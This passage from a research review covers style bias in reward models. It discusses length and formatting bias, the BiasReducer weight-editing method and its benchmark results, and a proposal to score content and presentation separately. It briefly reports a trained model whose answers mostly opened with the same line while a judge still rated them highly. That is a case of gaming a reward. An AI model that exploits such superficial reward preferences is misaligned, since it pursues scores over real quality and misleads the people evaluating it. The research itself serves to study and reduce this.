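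Disagreement may have risen for list structure and flattery because, before the extra training, the models already chose structured answers about as often as people did and flattering ones less often. The new pairs, in which the losing answer had the feature, still trained them to penalize it. Votes on neutral rewrites would not add this penalty, since they are meant to keep style from affecting a reward model's scores.

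Participants in this study never compared competing answers written in the same neutral style, and the researchers used the participants' votes only to test the reward models.

### Editing a reward model after training

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, reduce the influence of style without retraining. The reward models they edit convert each answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and multiply it by a list of weights, *w*, to get the score. The researchers find the direction *C* in which *h* tends to move when an answer has more of some attribute, such as length or confidence. They then subtract part of that direction from the weights:

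$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

With λ = 0 nothing changes, and with λ = 1 movement along *C* no longer affects the score. The model's numbers may mix length with useful content, so a large edit can remove some of both. The researchers therefore choose the edit that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than 2 percentage points. For each new set of answers, they combine edits for up to four attributes.

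One of their tests uses 1,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena that went against length and formatting. In each pair, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter chose the other one. Nobody rewrote the answers. The table shows the average accuracy of five reward models on this test and two others:

| Test | Unedited | Best retraining method | BiasReducer |
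|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes against length and formatting | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| RM-Bench pairs in which the correct answer is plainer | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, a test of superficial biases | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The 18-point gain on the Arena votes is large, but a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. The test therefore shows that the edited models favour length less, but it doesn't show that they judge content better. An accuracy of 50.8% is also no better than guessing. A fairer test would include pairs in which people chose the longer answer, in the proportion found in ordinary votes.

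Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did not collect human judgments of neutral rewrites. Their Arena voters saw the original answers, so some may have chosen an answer because it was shorter.

### Where the trained model's style would come from

The style a reward model favors affects how a language model trained with it writes. When Liu and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen3-4B with an unedited reward model, its average answer grew from 274 words to 331. With the edited reward model, the average was 285. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, rated 74% of the answers as unnecessarily wordy after training with the unedited reward model and 58% after training with the edited one. It also rated the answers slightly higher for quality after training with the edited reward model, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29.

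If the reward ignored style completely, much of the language model's style would come from the text and example answers it had learned from earlier. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes moving too far from the starting model, which would help preserve that style. Content would also affect style, since a longer answer has room for more correct claims.

A reward model trained on neutral text but used on ordinary answers could affect style less predictably, for example by favouring prose that resembles the rewriter's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models can respond to the style of particular language models, although this accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their rankings on average and 4% to 16% in individual cases.

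A good score doesn't guarantee varied writing either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models against model judges. In one case, 94% of the trained model's answers opened with the same line, even though a separate evaluator rated the answers highly.

Developers who care about style could give it a separate reward. One reward model would score the content of the neutral version, and another would score the presentation of the original:

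$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{content}}(\text{neutral version}) + k \times r_{\text{presentation}}(\text{original})$$

Researchers could train the presentation model on people's comparisons of two versions of the same answer, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues collected. The people comparing them would need to see the request, because a style that suits a lawyer may not suit a teenager. The researchers would also have to confirm that the two versions have the same content. A language model could check this, as one did for *RMGAP*, the test of reward models with four differently styled answers to each question. It rated each set of answers for variety of style and consistency of meaning.

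The developers would still have to choose the weight *k*, just as the organizers of a two-score ranking do. A safer rule would count presentation only when the content scores are nearly equal. A clear layout could then decide between two correct answers about lead, but it couldn't put a wrong answer above a right one unless the content model had given them nearly equal scores.
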